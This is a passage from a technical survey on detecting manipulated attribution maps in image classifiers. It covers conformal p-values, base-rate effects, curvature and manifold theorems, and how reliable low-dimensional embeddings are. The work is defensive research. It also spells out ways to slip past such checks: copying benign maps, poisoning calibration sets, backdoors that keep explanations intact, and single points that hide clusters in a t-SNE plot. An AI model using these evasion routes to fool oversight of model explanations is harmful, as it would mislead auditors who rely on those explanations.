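*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) compares such scores on the related problem of recognising images unlike any the network trained on, using the activations in its second-to-last layer. With each threshold set to accept 95% of familiar CIFAR-10 images, the nearest-neighbour score, with $k=50$, wrongly accepted 29% of unfamiliar images on average, against 38% for the Mahalanobis distance. The Mahalanobis distance did better on three of the five collections of unfamiliar images, but it wrongly accepted 68% and 84% of the images in the other two.

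Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, link much of the Mahalanobis distance's inconsistent performance to the length of the activation vectors. In one network, the lengths varied far more than a Gaussian model allows, and images with short vectors received low anomaly scores whether or not they were familiar. Scaling every vector to length 1 consistently improved the results across 44 ImageNet networks, and the corrected distance beat methods based on the angle between vectors, including nearest neighbours on scaled vectors. It is therefore unclear which score works best even for activations, and because none of these experiments scored attribution maps, they are only a rough guide to which would work best in the proposed check. The problem with length probably carries over, because the overall magnitude of a map also varies for harmless reasons.

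Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that differences in vector length also make PCA's reconstruction error less useful for detection, so they scale the vectors before applying a Gaussian kernel. The kernel matrix for ImageNet's 1,281,167 training images would have about 1.6 trillion entries, so they approximate it. One of their approximations compares each image with a limited set of landmarks. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) used 2,000 to 5,000 landmarks in its version of the method. A reference set of a few thousand attribution maps is small enough to use the full kernel matrix.

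### Turning a score into a p-value

To interpret a nearest-neighbour distance of 14, the defender needs to know how often benign maps score that high. The defender estimates this by splitting the benign reference set in two, fitting the reduction and the score on one part, and computing scores for the maps in the other part, called the calibration set. The maps used for fitting would score too low, because each is its own nearest neighbour and the PCA directions are those that best reconstruct these maps.

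If the $n$ calibration maps have scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$ and the new map has score $s$, the conformal p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s\}}{n+1}$$

Suppose 4 of 999 calibration maps score at least as high as the new map. Then $p = (1+4)/(999+1) = 0.005$. A benign map would have at most a 0.5% chance of getting a p-value this low. The probability that the new map is benign also depends on how common manipulated maps are, so it need not be 0.5%.

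The guarantee comes from ranking the new map's score among the scores of the 999 calibration maps. If the new map is benign, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places, so it has a 5 in 1,000 chance of being in the top five. This requires the 1,000 maps to be exchangeable, which means that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent maps from the same source are exchangeable. If all the calibration maps came from the scans of ten patients, a map from an eleventh patient would not be exchangeable with them.

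*Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) notes that the guarantee on false alarms comes from the calibration procedure and not from the detector, so it holds even if the score is poor. At a threshold of 0.01, a score drawn at random would also give false alarms on 1% of benign maps, but it would catch only 1% of the manipulated ones.

The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets that the defender might have collected, as Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, stress. A defender has only one such set, and it may be unlucky. For scores without ties, they give the distribution of the actual false-alarm rate at threshold $\alpha$ as

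$$\mathrm{Beta}(\ell,\; n+1-\ell), \qquad \ell = \lfloor (n+1)\alpha\rfloor$$

With 999 calibration maps and a threshold of 0.01, the false-alarm rate follows a Beta(10, 990) distribution across calibration sets, and 95% of sets give a rate between about 0.5% and 1.7%. Bates and colleagues also construct adjusted p-values that are valid for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%. The adjustment makes manipulated maps harder to catch because it raises the smallest possible p-value, from about 0.001 to 0.0046 with 1,000 calibration maps.

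### Why most alarms may be false

Consider a service that classifies 10,000 images a day, 10 of which come with a manipulated explanation. The check detects 90% of the manipulated maps and gives a false alarm on 1% of the benign ones. It then raises about 9 true alarms and about 100 false ones. By Bayes' theorem, the share of alarms that are real is

$$P(\text{manipulated}\mid\text{alarm}) = \frac{0.001\times 0.9}{0.001\times 0.9 + 0.999\times 0.01} \approx 0.083$$

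An alarm raises the chance of manipulation from 0.1% to roughly 8%, which may justify a second look. But if the service blocked every flagged prediction, it would reject about 100 sound ones a day to stop 9 manipulated ones.

People who overlook how rare attacks are commit the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson considered a small computer network with 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real. Based on studies of operators in power stations and factories, he expects staff to stop trusting a system long before its alarms become that unreliable.

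In the image example, better detection would barely increase the share of alarms that are real. Even if the check caught all 10 manipulated maps, that share would be only 9%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to 47%, but only if detection stayed at 90%, and a stricter threshold normally lowers detection. With 999 calibration maps, the lowest possible p-value is 0.001, which a map gets only by scoring higher than all of them.

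A defender who can wait until the end of the day can choose the threshold for the whole batch with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $j$ for which

$$p_{(j)} \le \frac{jq}{m}$$

and flags the $j$ maps with the smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues prove that, with conformal p-values, the expected share of false alarms among the flagged maps stays at or below $q$, again on average over calibration sets. This takes many calibration maps when attacks are rare. To flag 10 maps out of 10,000 with $q=0.1$, the procedure needs p-values of 0.0001 or less, and therefore at least 9,999 calibration maps. With 999, it flags either at least 100 maps or none at all.

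### Usual overall, for the class or for the image

Whether an attribution map is unusual depends on its context. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, define a conditional anomaly as an observation that has a low probability given its context. Their detector, KNN-CAD, looks for predictions that are unusual for a given input. For attribution maps, the defender can ask whether the map is usual among all benign maps, among benign maps with the same predicted label, or for this particular image. The table answers these questions for four attacks on a photograph of a dog standing on the left, and a detector could raise an alarm wherever the answer is no.

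| Predicted label and map | Usual overall? | Usual for the predicted class? | Usual for this image? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dog", with a plain square as the map | No | No | No |
| "Dog", with a map copied from a photograph of a cat | Yes | Perhaps not | No |
| "Dog", with a map copied from a photograph of a dog on the right | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Sandbar", with the map still on the dog | Yes | Perhaps not | Yes, if the test ignores the label |

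The overall test makes the best use of scarce data because it pools all benign maps into one reference set. It can detect shapes that no benign image produces, such as the square, but not an exact copy of another image's benign map, which is ordinary by definition.

Ko and Lim (2021), in *Unsupervised Detection of Adversarial Examples with Model Explanations*, built a test for ordinary adversarial examples. They sorted the gradient maps of handwritten digits by predicted label and trained one small network per label to compress each map from 784 numbers to 64 and reconstruct it. The test runs a new map through the network for its predicted label and raises an alarm if the reconstruction error exceeds that label's threshold. Replacing the ten networks with ten PCA models would give a version of the proposed check.

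The score must measure the distance to the average map of the predicted class, not the closest class. The Mahalanobis detector that Müller and Hein study computes the distance to every class average and keeps the smallest. That suits a search for pictures that belong to no class, but it would hide a mismatch between map and label. Suppose a dog's map has the predicted label "sandbar" and is 2 away from the average dog map and 9 away from the average sandbar map. The detector would keep the distance of 2, which looks normal, and ignore the distance of 9 to the predicted class.

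Calibrating each class separately requires many benign maps. A class with 50 calibration maps can't produce a p-value below 1/51, or about 0.02, so a test with a threshold of 0.01 would never flag an explanation for that class. Giving each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes 999 calibration maps would take 999,000 benign maps. The defender can instead pool the class-conditional scores into one calibration set. The intended false-alarm rate then holds over all images together, but the actual rate may be much higher for some classes than for others.

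The image-conditional test could expose copied maps that the other two miss, but it is the hardest to build. A fixed model and method normally give one map per image, so the defender has no sample of benign maps for that image to compare it with. The defender has to predict the map from another source and score the difference:

$$s(x, h) = \lVert h - \hat{h}(x)\rVert$$

Here $h$ is the map that accompanies image $x$, and $\hat{h}(x)$ is the predicted map. The prediction could be the average map of the most similar benign images, or another network's map for the same image. Carmichael and Scheirer describe a defence by Schneider and colleagues that used an ensemble of 35 networks for comparison. The defender can calibrate this score like any other, but most false alarms may come from images whose maps are hard to predict, such as cluttered scenes. The comparison fails if the attack shifts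 the predicted map in the same way.

An explanation-preserving attack leaves the map where we would expect it for the image, so an image-conditional test also needs to use the label. If the label is "sandbar", for example, the test could compare the map with the one that a second network produces for that class on the same photograph.

### When the reference set contains forged maps

Forged maps in the calibration set can stop the check from working without any visible sign. Suppose 10 of 999 calibration maps are forged and have very high scores, and a new forged map scores above all 989 benign maps but below those 10. Its p-value is 11/1,000, or 0.011, so it passes at a threshold of 0.01. Without the forged calibration maps, its p-value would have been 1/990, or about 0.001.

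Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025) prove in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* that this kind of contamination keeps the false-alarm rate at or below its target, provided that outliers tend to score higher than normal data. Their experiments on nine datasets, none of which consisted of attribution maps, also showed fewer false alarms than intended and some loss of detection. If an attacker instead plants maps with unusually low scores, benign maps look extreme by comparison and the false-alarm rate rises. This could help an attacker who wants staff to stop reading alarms.

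Deleting the highest-scoring calibration maps as a precaution can increase false alarms. Removing the top 10 from a clean set of 999 raises the false-alarm rate at a threshold of 0.01 from 1% to 1.9%. Bashari and colleagues propose that a person inspect the highest-scoring items, perhaps 50 of them, and remove only confirmed outliers. This may be difficult for attribution maps, because a map copied from another image can look plausible. Checking where each reference image came from is probably more reliable than judging its map by eye.

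If enough of the maps used to fit PCA share a forged pattern, PCA may keep that pattern as a component, and new maps with the same pattern will then have a small reconstruction error. A clean calibration set would not fix this, because it only sets the threshold.

### When the camera or the population changes

Benign maps can also change while the threshold stays the same. A new camera may add noise that scatters the scores of gradient maps, or a hospital may start to admit much older patients than those in its reference set. Exchangeability then fails without any attack. If the new camera pushes 6% of benign maps past the threshold instead of 1%, the service with 10,000 images a day gets about 600 false alarms, and only 1.5% of its alarms are real. A drop in scores is harder to notice. If the new camera produces cleaner images and lower scores, false alarms become rarer, and forged maps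 may score below the threshold, which is now too high.

A change in the mix of classes can have the same effect. If sandbar maps tend to score higher than dog maps, additional beach photographs in summer raise the overall false-alarm rate, even though neither kind of map has changed. Calibrating each class separately avoids this particular problem.

The defender can test for a shift by computing p-values for new images known to be benign. They should spread evenly between 0 and 1. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) describes such a test in particle physics, where uneven p-values for ordinary background collisions showed that the reference collisions did not match them. A correction based on a density ratio, which measures how much more common each kind of event is in one set than in the other, restored the match. For attribution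 maps, with $w$ as the ratio of new to old frequency, the corrected p-value would be

$$p_w = \frac{w(z) + \sum_{i:\, s_i \ge s} w(z_i)}{w(z) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w(z_i)}$$

If every weight is 1, this is the ordinary conformal p-value. The correction cannot help with kinds of maps that never occurred under the old conditions, because the calibration set has no examples of them to reweight. If the defender estimates the ratio from incoming images that include attacks, the correction will treat the forged maps as part of the new benign distribution.

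Evenly spread p-values don't prove that the data are unchanged. *Conformal Blindness* (2026) shows that p-values can stay uniform after a drastic change, even with the best possible score based on full knowledge of the old distribution. Adding each new image to the calibration set doesn't solve the problem. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) points out that p-values computed this way drift back towards uniformity as observations from after the change accumulate, even though the change persists. It is safer to collect a fresh set of trusted images from the new camera or population and recalibrate, and to refit the embedding if the new benign maps have a different shape.

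## When theory says a manipulated explanation leaves the benign distribution

Even a well-calibrated check fails if manipulated maps look like benign ones. Two theorems help explain why attribution maps are so easy to manipulate. One bounds how much a map can change when an attacker alters the image, and the other describes how much control an attacker gains by altering the model. Neither compares the manipulated map with a set of benign maps, as the check must.

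### Curvature limits how far a map can move

The images to which a network gives the same score for the predicted class form a surface in pixel space called a level set, much as points at the same altitude form a contour line on a hillside. The gradient at each image is perpendicular to this surface. A short step along the surface leaves the score unchanged. It barely turns the gradient where the surface is nearly flat, but can turn it a long way where the surface bends sharply.

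*Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* makes this precise for gradient maps scaled to length 1, $h(x)=\nabla g(x)/\lVert\nabla g(x)\rVert$, where $g$ is the score of the predicted class. For two nearby images $p$ and $p_0$ on the same level set,

$$\lVert h(p)-h(p_0)\rVert \;\le\; |\lambda_{\max}|\, d_g(p,p_0) \;\le\; \beta C\, d_g(p,p_0)$$

Here $d_g$ is the length of the shortest path between the two images that stays on the level set. A principal curvature measures how sharply the surface bends in a particular direction, and $\lambda_{\max}$ is the one with the largest absolute value in the neighbourhood. On a sphere of radius 10, every principal curvature has size 0.1, so a path of length 1 can change the map by at most 0.1. On a sphere of radius 0.5, the limit for the same path is 2, which does not restrict the map because two vectors of length 1 are never more than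 2 apart.

The factor $\beta C$ connects curvature to the design of the network. Many networks use an activation function called ReLU, which passes positive inputs on unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. As Sarpong and Commey explain, this makes the prediction piecewise linear and the gradient map piecewise constant. The map stays the same within a region of pixel space and jumps at the border, where the level set has a kink and its curvature is infinite. The theorem therefore assumes a smooth substitute for ReLU,

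$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z)=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(1+e^{\beta z}\right)$$

For large $\beta$, this function is almost identical to ReLU. A smaller $\beta$ spreads the bend at zero over a wider range of inputs. The function's second derivative never exceeds $\beta/4$.

The proof first bounds the network's second derivatives by $\beta\tilde C$, where the constant $\tilde C$ is a sum of products of the sizes of the network's weight matrices. Dividing this by $c$, the smallest gradient length in the neighbourhood, gives a bound on the curvature, so $C=\tilde C/c$. Adding up the curvature along the path then gives a bound on how far the map can move. This bound is tighter when activations are smoother, weights are smaller and gradients are larger.

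The path length $d_g$ can be much greater than the straight-line distance between two images, so images that look the same may have very different maps even if the curvature is moderate. The theorem covers only gradient maps and a constant score. Experiments in the paper suggest that something similar holds for LRP, but the paper does not prove it.

β-smoothing is a defence based on the bound. It leaves the classifier unchanged but computes the map as if the network used softplus with $\beta$ near 1. For a one-layer network, this is equivalent to SmoothGrad with infinitely many noisy copies of the input. β-smoothing needs one forward and one backward pass, while SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50 of each. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can target the smoothed maps directly, but the paper reports that they are substantially harder to manipulate than unsmoothed ones.

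Other defences change how the network is trained. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) combines softplus activations with penalties on large weights and large second derivatives, and reports gradient maps that are more stable under random changes to the image. *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022) protects the ranking of features by training the network to widen the gaps between their scores, without penalising curvature.

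The bound limits how much an attack can raise the proposed check's score. By the triangle inequality, moving a map by 0.1 can raise its distance to the $k$-th nearest reference map by at most 0.1, and the same limit applies to the PCA reconstruction error. The check would need a guarantee that manipulation raises the score by at least some amount, which the theorem does not provide. A map could move as far as the bound allows and end up among other benign maps.

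Smoothing may therefore both weaken an attack and make it harder to detect. But smoothed maps are also less noisy, so the benign maps may lie closer together, which might make a small movement easier to notice. Experiments are needed to determine which effect is larger.

### Training leaves most directions free

Natural images fill only a tiny part of pixel space, since random pixel values almost never produce anything like a photograph. According to the manifold hypothesis, natural images lie on or near a surface, the image manifold, whose dimension $d$ is much smaller than the number of pixel values $D$. Training and test images show how a classifier behaves along this surface, but the gradient also depends on how the classifier's output would change if the image moved off it.

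Suppose a dataset contains only two-pixel images in which both pixels are equally bright. One model uses the first pixel as its score, another uses the second, and a third uses their average. All three give the same score to every image in the dataset, so their predictions on these images cannot distinguish them, but their gradient maps are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5).

*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* extends this idea to curved manifolds and to any classifier $g$ with bounded derivatives. For any choice of target map $h^t(x)$, there is another classifier $\tilde g$ such that, for every image $x$ on the manifold,

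$$\tilde g(x)=g(x) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{MSE}\big(h_{\tilde g}(x),\,h^t(x)\big)\le \frac{d}{D}$$

Both classifiers have the same training, validation and test error. The proof keeps the $d$ components of the gradient that point along the manifold and sets the other $D-d$ equal to the target. If all scores are scaled to lie between −0.5 and 0.5, each of the $d$ remaining squared errors is at most 1, so the mean over all $D$ components is at most $d/D$. For images of 32 by 32 pixels on a 10-dimensional manifold, this bound is 10/1,024, or about 0.01.

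The theorem also holds for the gradient multiplied by the input and for a simplified form of LRP. It guarantees that the second classifier exists, but not that anyone can find it, and it assumes that the data lie exactly on a manifold. The paper's experiments came close to the theoretical result. The manipulated networks produced the number 42 as the map for test images of digits, clothing and everyday objects, while their accuracy changed by about 0.2 percent.

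Smoothing the gradient does not solve this problem. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) compares two models that agree on all realistic data but have different gradients. Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad all assigned relevance to a variable that should have received none.

The remedy proposed in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* is tangent-space projection. The tangent space at an image contains the directions in which the image can change slightly while staying on the manifold. If $q_1,\dots,q_d$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span this space, the projected map is

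$$\hat h(x)=P_x\,h(x), \qquad P_x=\sum_{i=1}^{d}q_iq_i^\top$$

In the two-pixel example, the only tangent direction is for both pixels to brighten equally. Projecting onto it turns all three models' maps into (0.5, 0.5). Projection also makes the gradient maps of any two models identical if the models agree on the whole manifold. Noppel and Wressnegger point out that the projection depends only on the dataset, which makes it useful against manipulated models.

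The tangent space is hard to find. For digits and clothing, the paper fitted a flat surface through each image's nearest neighbours in the training set. The CIFAR-10 images were too far apart for this, so the paper trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, and derived the tangent directions from its decoder. This took about 48 hours on four graphics processors. The paper describes finding the tangent space as computationally demanding and challenging for high-dimensional datasets such as ImageNet. It also tested attacks aimed directly at the projected maps, and found these maps considerably more robust than ordinary ones.

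### The image manifold and the distribution of maps

Tangent-space projection and the PCA step of the proposed check both project an attribution map onto a few directions. Tangent-space projection takes these directions from images and uses a different set for each image, whereas PCA takes them from benign attribution maps and uses the same set for every map. A map that points away from the image manifold can still be typical of benign maps.

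*The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) measured how much of a benign map lies in the tangent space by dividing the length of the projected map by the length of the original. The test images were 32 by 32 pixel digits that a generative model produced on a known 10-dimensional manifold. A random map would score about 0.1. The gradient maps of an ordinary network averaged 0.31, and multiplying the gradient by the input raised the average to 0.40. Squaring the score gives the share of a map's squared length that lies in the tangent space, which is about 10% for a score of 0.31. A large off-manifold component is therefore normal for gradient maps and is not by itself a sign of manipulation.

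Adversarial training, which trains the network on deliberately altered images, raised the average to 0.68. Bordt and colleagues consider the increase desirable because they find that maps closer to the tangent space are more structured and informative. People who were shown the two parts of a map chose the tangent part as more structured in 580 of 600 comparisons and never chose the other part.

They also prove that good accuracy does not guarantee such alignment. They construct a classifier that makes no test errors, yet more than 49% of its gradients lie entirely in the tangent space and more than 49% are perpendicular to it. Nobody has manipulated this classifier, but an alarm for off-manifold maps would flag about half of its explanations. A random map from the tangent space would pass with a perfect value of 1 and would even look structured, although it has nothing to do with the model.

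The two-pixel example shows the same mismatch. If the trusted model uses the first pixel, every map in the benign reference set is (1, 0). An altered model that averages the pixels produces the map (0.5, 0.5), which lies entirely in the tangent space but differs from every reference map. The proposed check would flag this map, although a test for off-manifold maps would accept it. The check's result depends on where the attacker's map falls relative to the reference maps, which varies with the attack.

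### Artificial maps and maps without a target

A map manipulated to show the number 42 or a line of text should stand out from benign maps, as a plain square should. This expectation is based on what benign maps look like, and neither theorem implies it. Whether a manipulated map stands out may also depend on the attribution method. Grad-CAM turns a single active grid cell into a soft blob, so a small square could look fairly ordinary in a Grad-CAM map but would be conspicuous in a scattered gradient map. If smoothing stops the attack partway, the map may still resemble the original more than the target.

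Some attackers choose no target and push the map as far from the original as they can. Nothing then steers the result towards the benign maps, although it could end up among them by chance. Such maps may share a recognisable flaw. In *The Perceived Fragility of Explanations in Audio Models* (2026), attacks on detectors of fake audio preserved the predictions but made the LRP maps more diffuse, for both real and fake recordings. These results are averages over many recordings, so they don't establish that a single map would look unusual, and image classifiers may behave differently.

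### Maps copied from other images

An attack that copies another image's benign map targets a point inside the benign distribution. Suppose the genuine map of a cat is 5 units from its $k$-th nearest reference map, and the forged map is 0.2 units from the cat's map. By the triangle inequality, the forged map's score can't exceed 5.2. If the threshold is 8, the forgery passes, and a more accurate copy would bring its score closer to the genuine map's.

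The copy is therefore hard to detect by its position alone, but the 0.2 units of copying error might have a typical pattern, such as fine speckle, that benign maps lack. The map may also not match the image or the predicted class, which the conditional tests in the previous section check for.

β-smoothing offers one possible way to build an image-conditional test. If smoothing brings a manipulated map back towards the original, as *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* reports, the defender could compute each map with and without smoothing and use the difference as the anomaly score. Smoothing also changes benign maps, so the score would need calibration like any other. The test would be weaker against an attacker who manages to control both maps.

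### Maps that the attack leaves alone

After an explanation-preserving attack, only the combination of the map and the new label can look odd. This problem also affects time series classifiers. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (2026) reports that attacks made targeted changes to predictions while keeping the explanation intact.

Noppel and Wressnegger observe that requiring similar explanations for similar images can help this attacker, who wants to change the prediction while keeping the map unchanged. A defender could instead require the map to change noticeably whenever the label does, but this would help an attacker who wants to change both. The curvature bound does not resolve this trade-off, because it applies only while the score stays constant.

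### Maps from a manipulated model

If the model itself is manipulated, the result depends on which model produced the reference maps. Noppel and Wressnegger cite work by Heo and colleagues in which manipulated models swapped the maps of two classes or produced the same map for every image. *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) also describes backdoors whose trigger changes the prediction but keeps the original map. The table shows what a check could detect in each case, assuming that the reference images contain no triggers.

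| Manipulation | Reference maps from the original model | Reference maps from the manipulated model |
|---|---|---|
| The same artificial map for every image | Every new map stands out | Nothing stands out |
| The maps of two classes exchanged | A test for each class may notice; a pooled test may not | Nothing stands out, even within a class |
| A trigger produces an artificial map | Maps of images with the trigger stand out | Maps of images with the trigger stand out |
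| A trigger changes the label but not the map | Only the combination of map and label may look odd | Only the combination of map and label may look odd |

A manipulated model may also shift every map by a small amount. Even if no single map crosses the threshold, the p-values for a batch of trusted images could reveal the shift by departing from a uniform distribution, provided the reference maps came from the original model. This departure would not show whether manipulation or a new camera caused the shift.

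*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* argues that the off-manifold components of a gradient map are essentially random because training does not determine them. Two unmanipulated networks with the same accuracy could therefore produce noticeably different maps. A defender who keeps the old reference set after legitimate retraining might mistake this difference for an attack, but to rebuild the set with the new network, the defender must know that network has not been manipulated.

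If the defender still has the trusted weights, comparing them with the weights in use would detect any alteration, including one that leaves every attribution map unchanged. If the model came from an outside supplier, the defender may have no trusted weights to compare against.

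## What a two-dimensional picture keeps and loses

The proposed check also fails if the reduction discards whatever distinguishes a manipulated map from genuine ones. A defender has to reduce the maps to two or three dimensions for a person to inspect them in a plot, but a detector can use any number of dimensions. The common measures of embedding quality describe how well a plot represents a whole dataset, so a plot can score well on them even if it hides a manipulated map.

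### Explained variance and the dropped axis

For PCA, the usual measure is explained variance, the share of the reference maps' total variance that the retained components keep. If the eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$ run from largest to smallest, the first $d$ components explain

$$\mathrm{EV}(d)=\frac{\lambda_1+\dots+\lambda_d}{\lambda_1+\lambda_2+\dots+\lambda_D}$$

Suppose benign maps vary around the origin along three independent axes with variances of 9, 4 and 0.01. PCA to two dimensions keeps 13/13.01 of the variance, or 99.92%. If an attacker produces a map at (0, 0, 1), it appears at (0, 0), in the centre of the plot. But benign maps have a standard deviation of only 0.1 on the dropped axis, so the manipulated map is 10 standard deviations from their mean on that axis.

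The reconstruction error is 1 for the manipulated map and typically about 0.1 for benign ones, so it can be used to detect the manipulation. The squared Mahalanobis distance on all three axes also works, at 100 against a benign average of 3. The plain distance to the nearest reference map separates the manipulated map much less clearly. That map is about 1 unit from its nearest neighbour, but so are a few benign maps on the sparse outer edge of a set of 2,000.

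Explained variance measures how much benign maps vary, but it doesn't measure how far a manipulated map could depart from them. Benign maps hardly vary along some axes, so those axes add almost nothing to the total variance, yet even a small departure along one of them would be very unusual for a benign map.

Real attribution maps have far more than one dropped axis, which makes the reconstruction error a weaker check. Suppose PCA drops 1,000 axes, each with normally distributed scores and a variance of 0.01. Benign maps then have a squared error of about 10, with a standard deviation of 0.45. Moving a map by 1 unit along one of these axes raises its squared error to about 11, only 2.2 standard deviations above normal. With a threshold that flags 1% of benign maps, the check would miss this manipulation slightly more than half the time. Keeping all 1,000 axes and using the Mahalanobis distance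 would not help, because the benign noise adds up in that distance too.

### Trustworthiness and continuity

t-SNE and UMAP have no explained variance, so people usually judge their plots by how well they preserve neighbours. A false neighbour is close in the plot but not in the original space, and a missing neighbour is close in the original space but not in the plot. Trustworthiness penalises false neighbours and continuity penalises missing ones. For $N$ points and neighbourhoods of size $k$, *In search of the most efficient and memory-saving visualization* (2023) defines them as

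$$T(k)=1-\frac{2}{Nk(2N-3k-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j\in U_i}(r_{ij}-k)$$

$$C(k)=1-\frac{2}{Nk(2N-3k-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j\in V_i}(\hat r_{ij}-k)$$

Here $U_i$ is the set of false neighbours of point $i$, and $r_{ij}$ is the rank of point $j$ by distance from $i$ in the original space. $V_i$ is the set of missing neighbours, and $\hat r_{ij}$ is the rank in the plot. With $k=10$, a false neighbour ranked 11th in the original space adds 1 to the sum, and one ranked 500th adds 490. A plot with no false or missing neighbours scores 1 on both measures.

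Averaging over all points hides single failures. Suppose one of 2,000 maps is a forgery that lies far from all the others, but the plot places it among the benign maps, where it becomes one of the ten nearest points for ten of them. It is the worst possible false neighbour for each of those ten, with a rank of 1,999 in the original space, yet trustworthiness falls by only 0.0005. The forgery's own neighbours in the plot may be correct, because they can be its ten nearest maps in the original space however far away they are.

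A plot can also score well on quality measures and still be useless. Machado, Behrisch and Telea (2025), in *Necessary but not Sufficient*, trained a network for ten rounds to copy a t-SNE plot, then let it move the points freely to raise an estimate of a chosen measure. The points collapsed towards a corner and the classes mixed, yet trustworthiness fell by only 0.02 when it was the chosen measure, and continuity by only 0.01. They conclude that a low value is a good reason to reject a plot, but that a plot with a high value may still be unfaithful.

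Neither measure directly assesses the empty space that makes a point or group look isolated. Ros, Arleo and Paulovich (2026), in *Measuring Distortion in the Empty Regions of Dimensionality Reduction Scatterplots*, scattered 2,000 points evenly over a flat square in three-dimensional space. PCA reproduced the square exactly, while t-SNE broke it into clusters separated by gaps, yet the two plots had nearly the same trustworthiness scores.

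Their alternative, the Gap Index, divides the plot into triangles with data points at the corners. It compares each triangle's share of the total area, $A'$, with the share $\hat A'$ that the same three points enclose in the original space:

$$D=\frac{A'-\hat A'}{\max(A',\hat A')}$$

A triangle that covers 4% of the plot but only 1% of the original area gets a value of 0.75, so the plot has stretched this gap. The index averages the size of $D$ over all triangles and gives large ones more weight. When Ros and colleagues opened artificial gaps in a plot of 5,000 points from a 200-dimensional ball, the index rose from 0.444 to 0.745, while trustworthiness and continuity stayed almost constant. They warn that in spaces with very many dimensions, the original triangles may all have similar areas, so the index mainly reflects how densely the points lie in the plot. Gradient maps with 50,176 scores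 could well have this problem.

To judge a single map, the defender needs a score for that map rather than an average. *Statistical method scDEED for detecting dubious 2D single-cell embeddings* describes one from biology. The method compares each point's neighbours before and after the embedding and marks the point as dubious if they differ too much. It might not mark the distant forgery described above, because the forgery's nearest maps can be the same before and after.

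### Different data with the same picture

A point's neighbours can keep their exact order even when their distances from it are almost equal. Bergam and colleagues prove that t-SNE then produces the same plot. They measure clustering with the silhouette score, $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$, where $a$ is a point's average distance to the rest of its own cluster and $b$ is its average distance to the nearest other cluster. The score approaches 1 for tight, widely separated clusters and is 0 if there is no separation.

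They prove that for any clustered dataset and any factor $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1, there is a second dataset whose average silhouette score is $\epsilon$ times as large and for which t-SNE has exactly the same set of possible final plots. Even a plot with perfect clusters therefore does not indicate how strongly the data cluster.

The proof extends the cancellation that hides an orthogonal pattern in a single map. Adding a constant to every squared distance in the dataset also leaves the t-SNE plot unchanged. Suppose two maps in the same cluster are 1 unit apart and two maps in different clusters are 3 units apart. Adding 100 to the squared distances changes the distances to 10.05 and 10.44. The silhouette score drops from 0.67 to 0.04, but the plot stays the same.

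Bergam and colleagues built an impostor of this kind for a real dataset of 2,638 cells with 50 measurements each. Its points were nearly equidistant, but its t-SNE plot was essentially indistinguishable from the real one. The impostor also kept the order of every point's neighbours. Trustworthiness and continuity depend only on this order, so they are the same for both datasets and can't be used to detect that one of the plots greatly exaggerates its clusters.

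A companion theorem shows that almost identical datasets can produce completely different t-SNE plots. For any two plots that t-SNE can produce from $n$ points, there are two datasets that produce them and whose squared distances differ by an arbitrarily small percentage. Bergam and colleagues demonstrated this with 200 equidistant points, where changing the squared distances by at most 1% produced strikingly different plots. High-dimensional data are often close to equidistant, so noisy gradient maps may be vulnerable to this, although the experiments did not include attribution maps.

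Many people run PCA before t-SNE, which breaks the exact equivalence, but Bergam and colleagues still found datasets with similar plots and very different silhouette scores. Ignoring a constant added to every squared distance can also be useful. In high dimensions, random noise adds roughly such a constant, and t-SNE may filter it out.

### A single point that hides the clusters

Bergam and colleagues made the two clusters disappear by adding one point at the mean, which illustrates a general weakness. If $n$ points are all 1 unit apart, their mean is about 0.71 units from each. A point placed there becomes the nearest neighbour of every other point and takes up much of the neighbour probability that held the clusters together. The effect is stronger at lower perplexities. Bergam and colleagues prove that, at a perplexity of 1, one added point can make a dataset with a silhouette score of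 0.42 indistinguishable from one with a score of 0.

The damage persisted in a simulated dataset of 5,000 points, whereas PCA showed the added point at the centre. In a collection of 2,225 news articles, 220 added points halved the silhouette score of the t-SNE plot. UMAP was less sensitive to a single point, but several points could considerably change the shape of its clusters.

In *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024) assume that adding or removing one point hardly moves the others. When they deleted single points from two simulated and two real datasets, the rest of the plot moved by an average of 3% to 7% of its overall size. They tested ordinary points, so their result is compatible with that of Bergam and colleagues, who chose points to do damage. An attacker who can get a map into a joint t-SNE run would also choose it deliberately,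 and could aim for the average of typical maps.

### Outliers among the benign points

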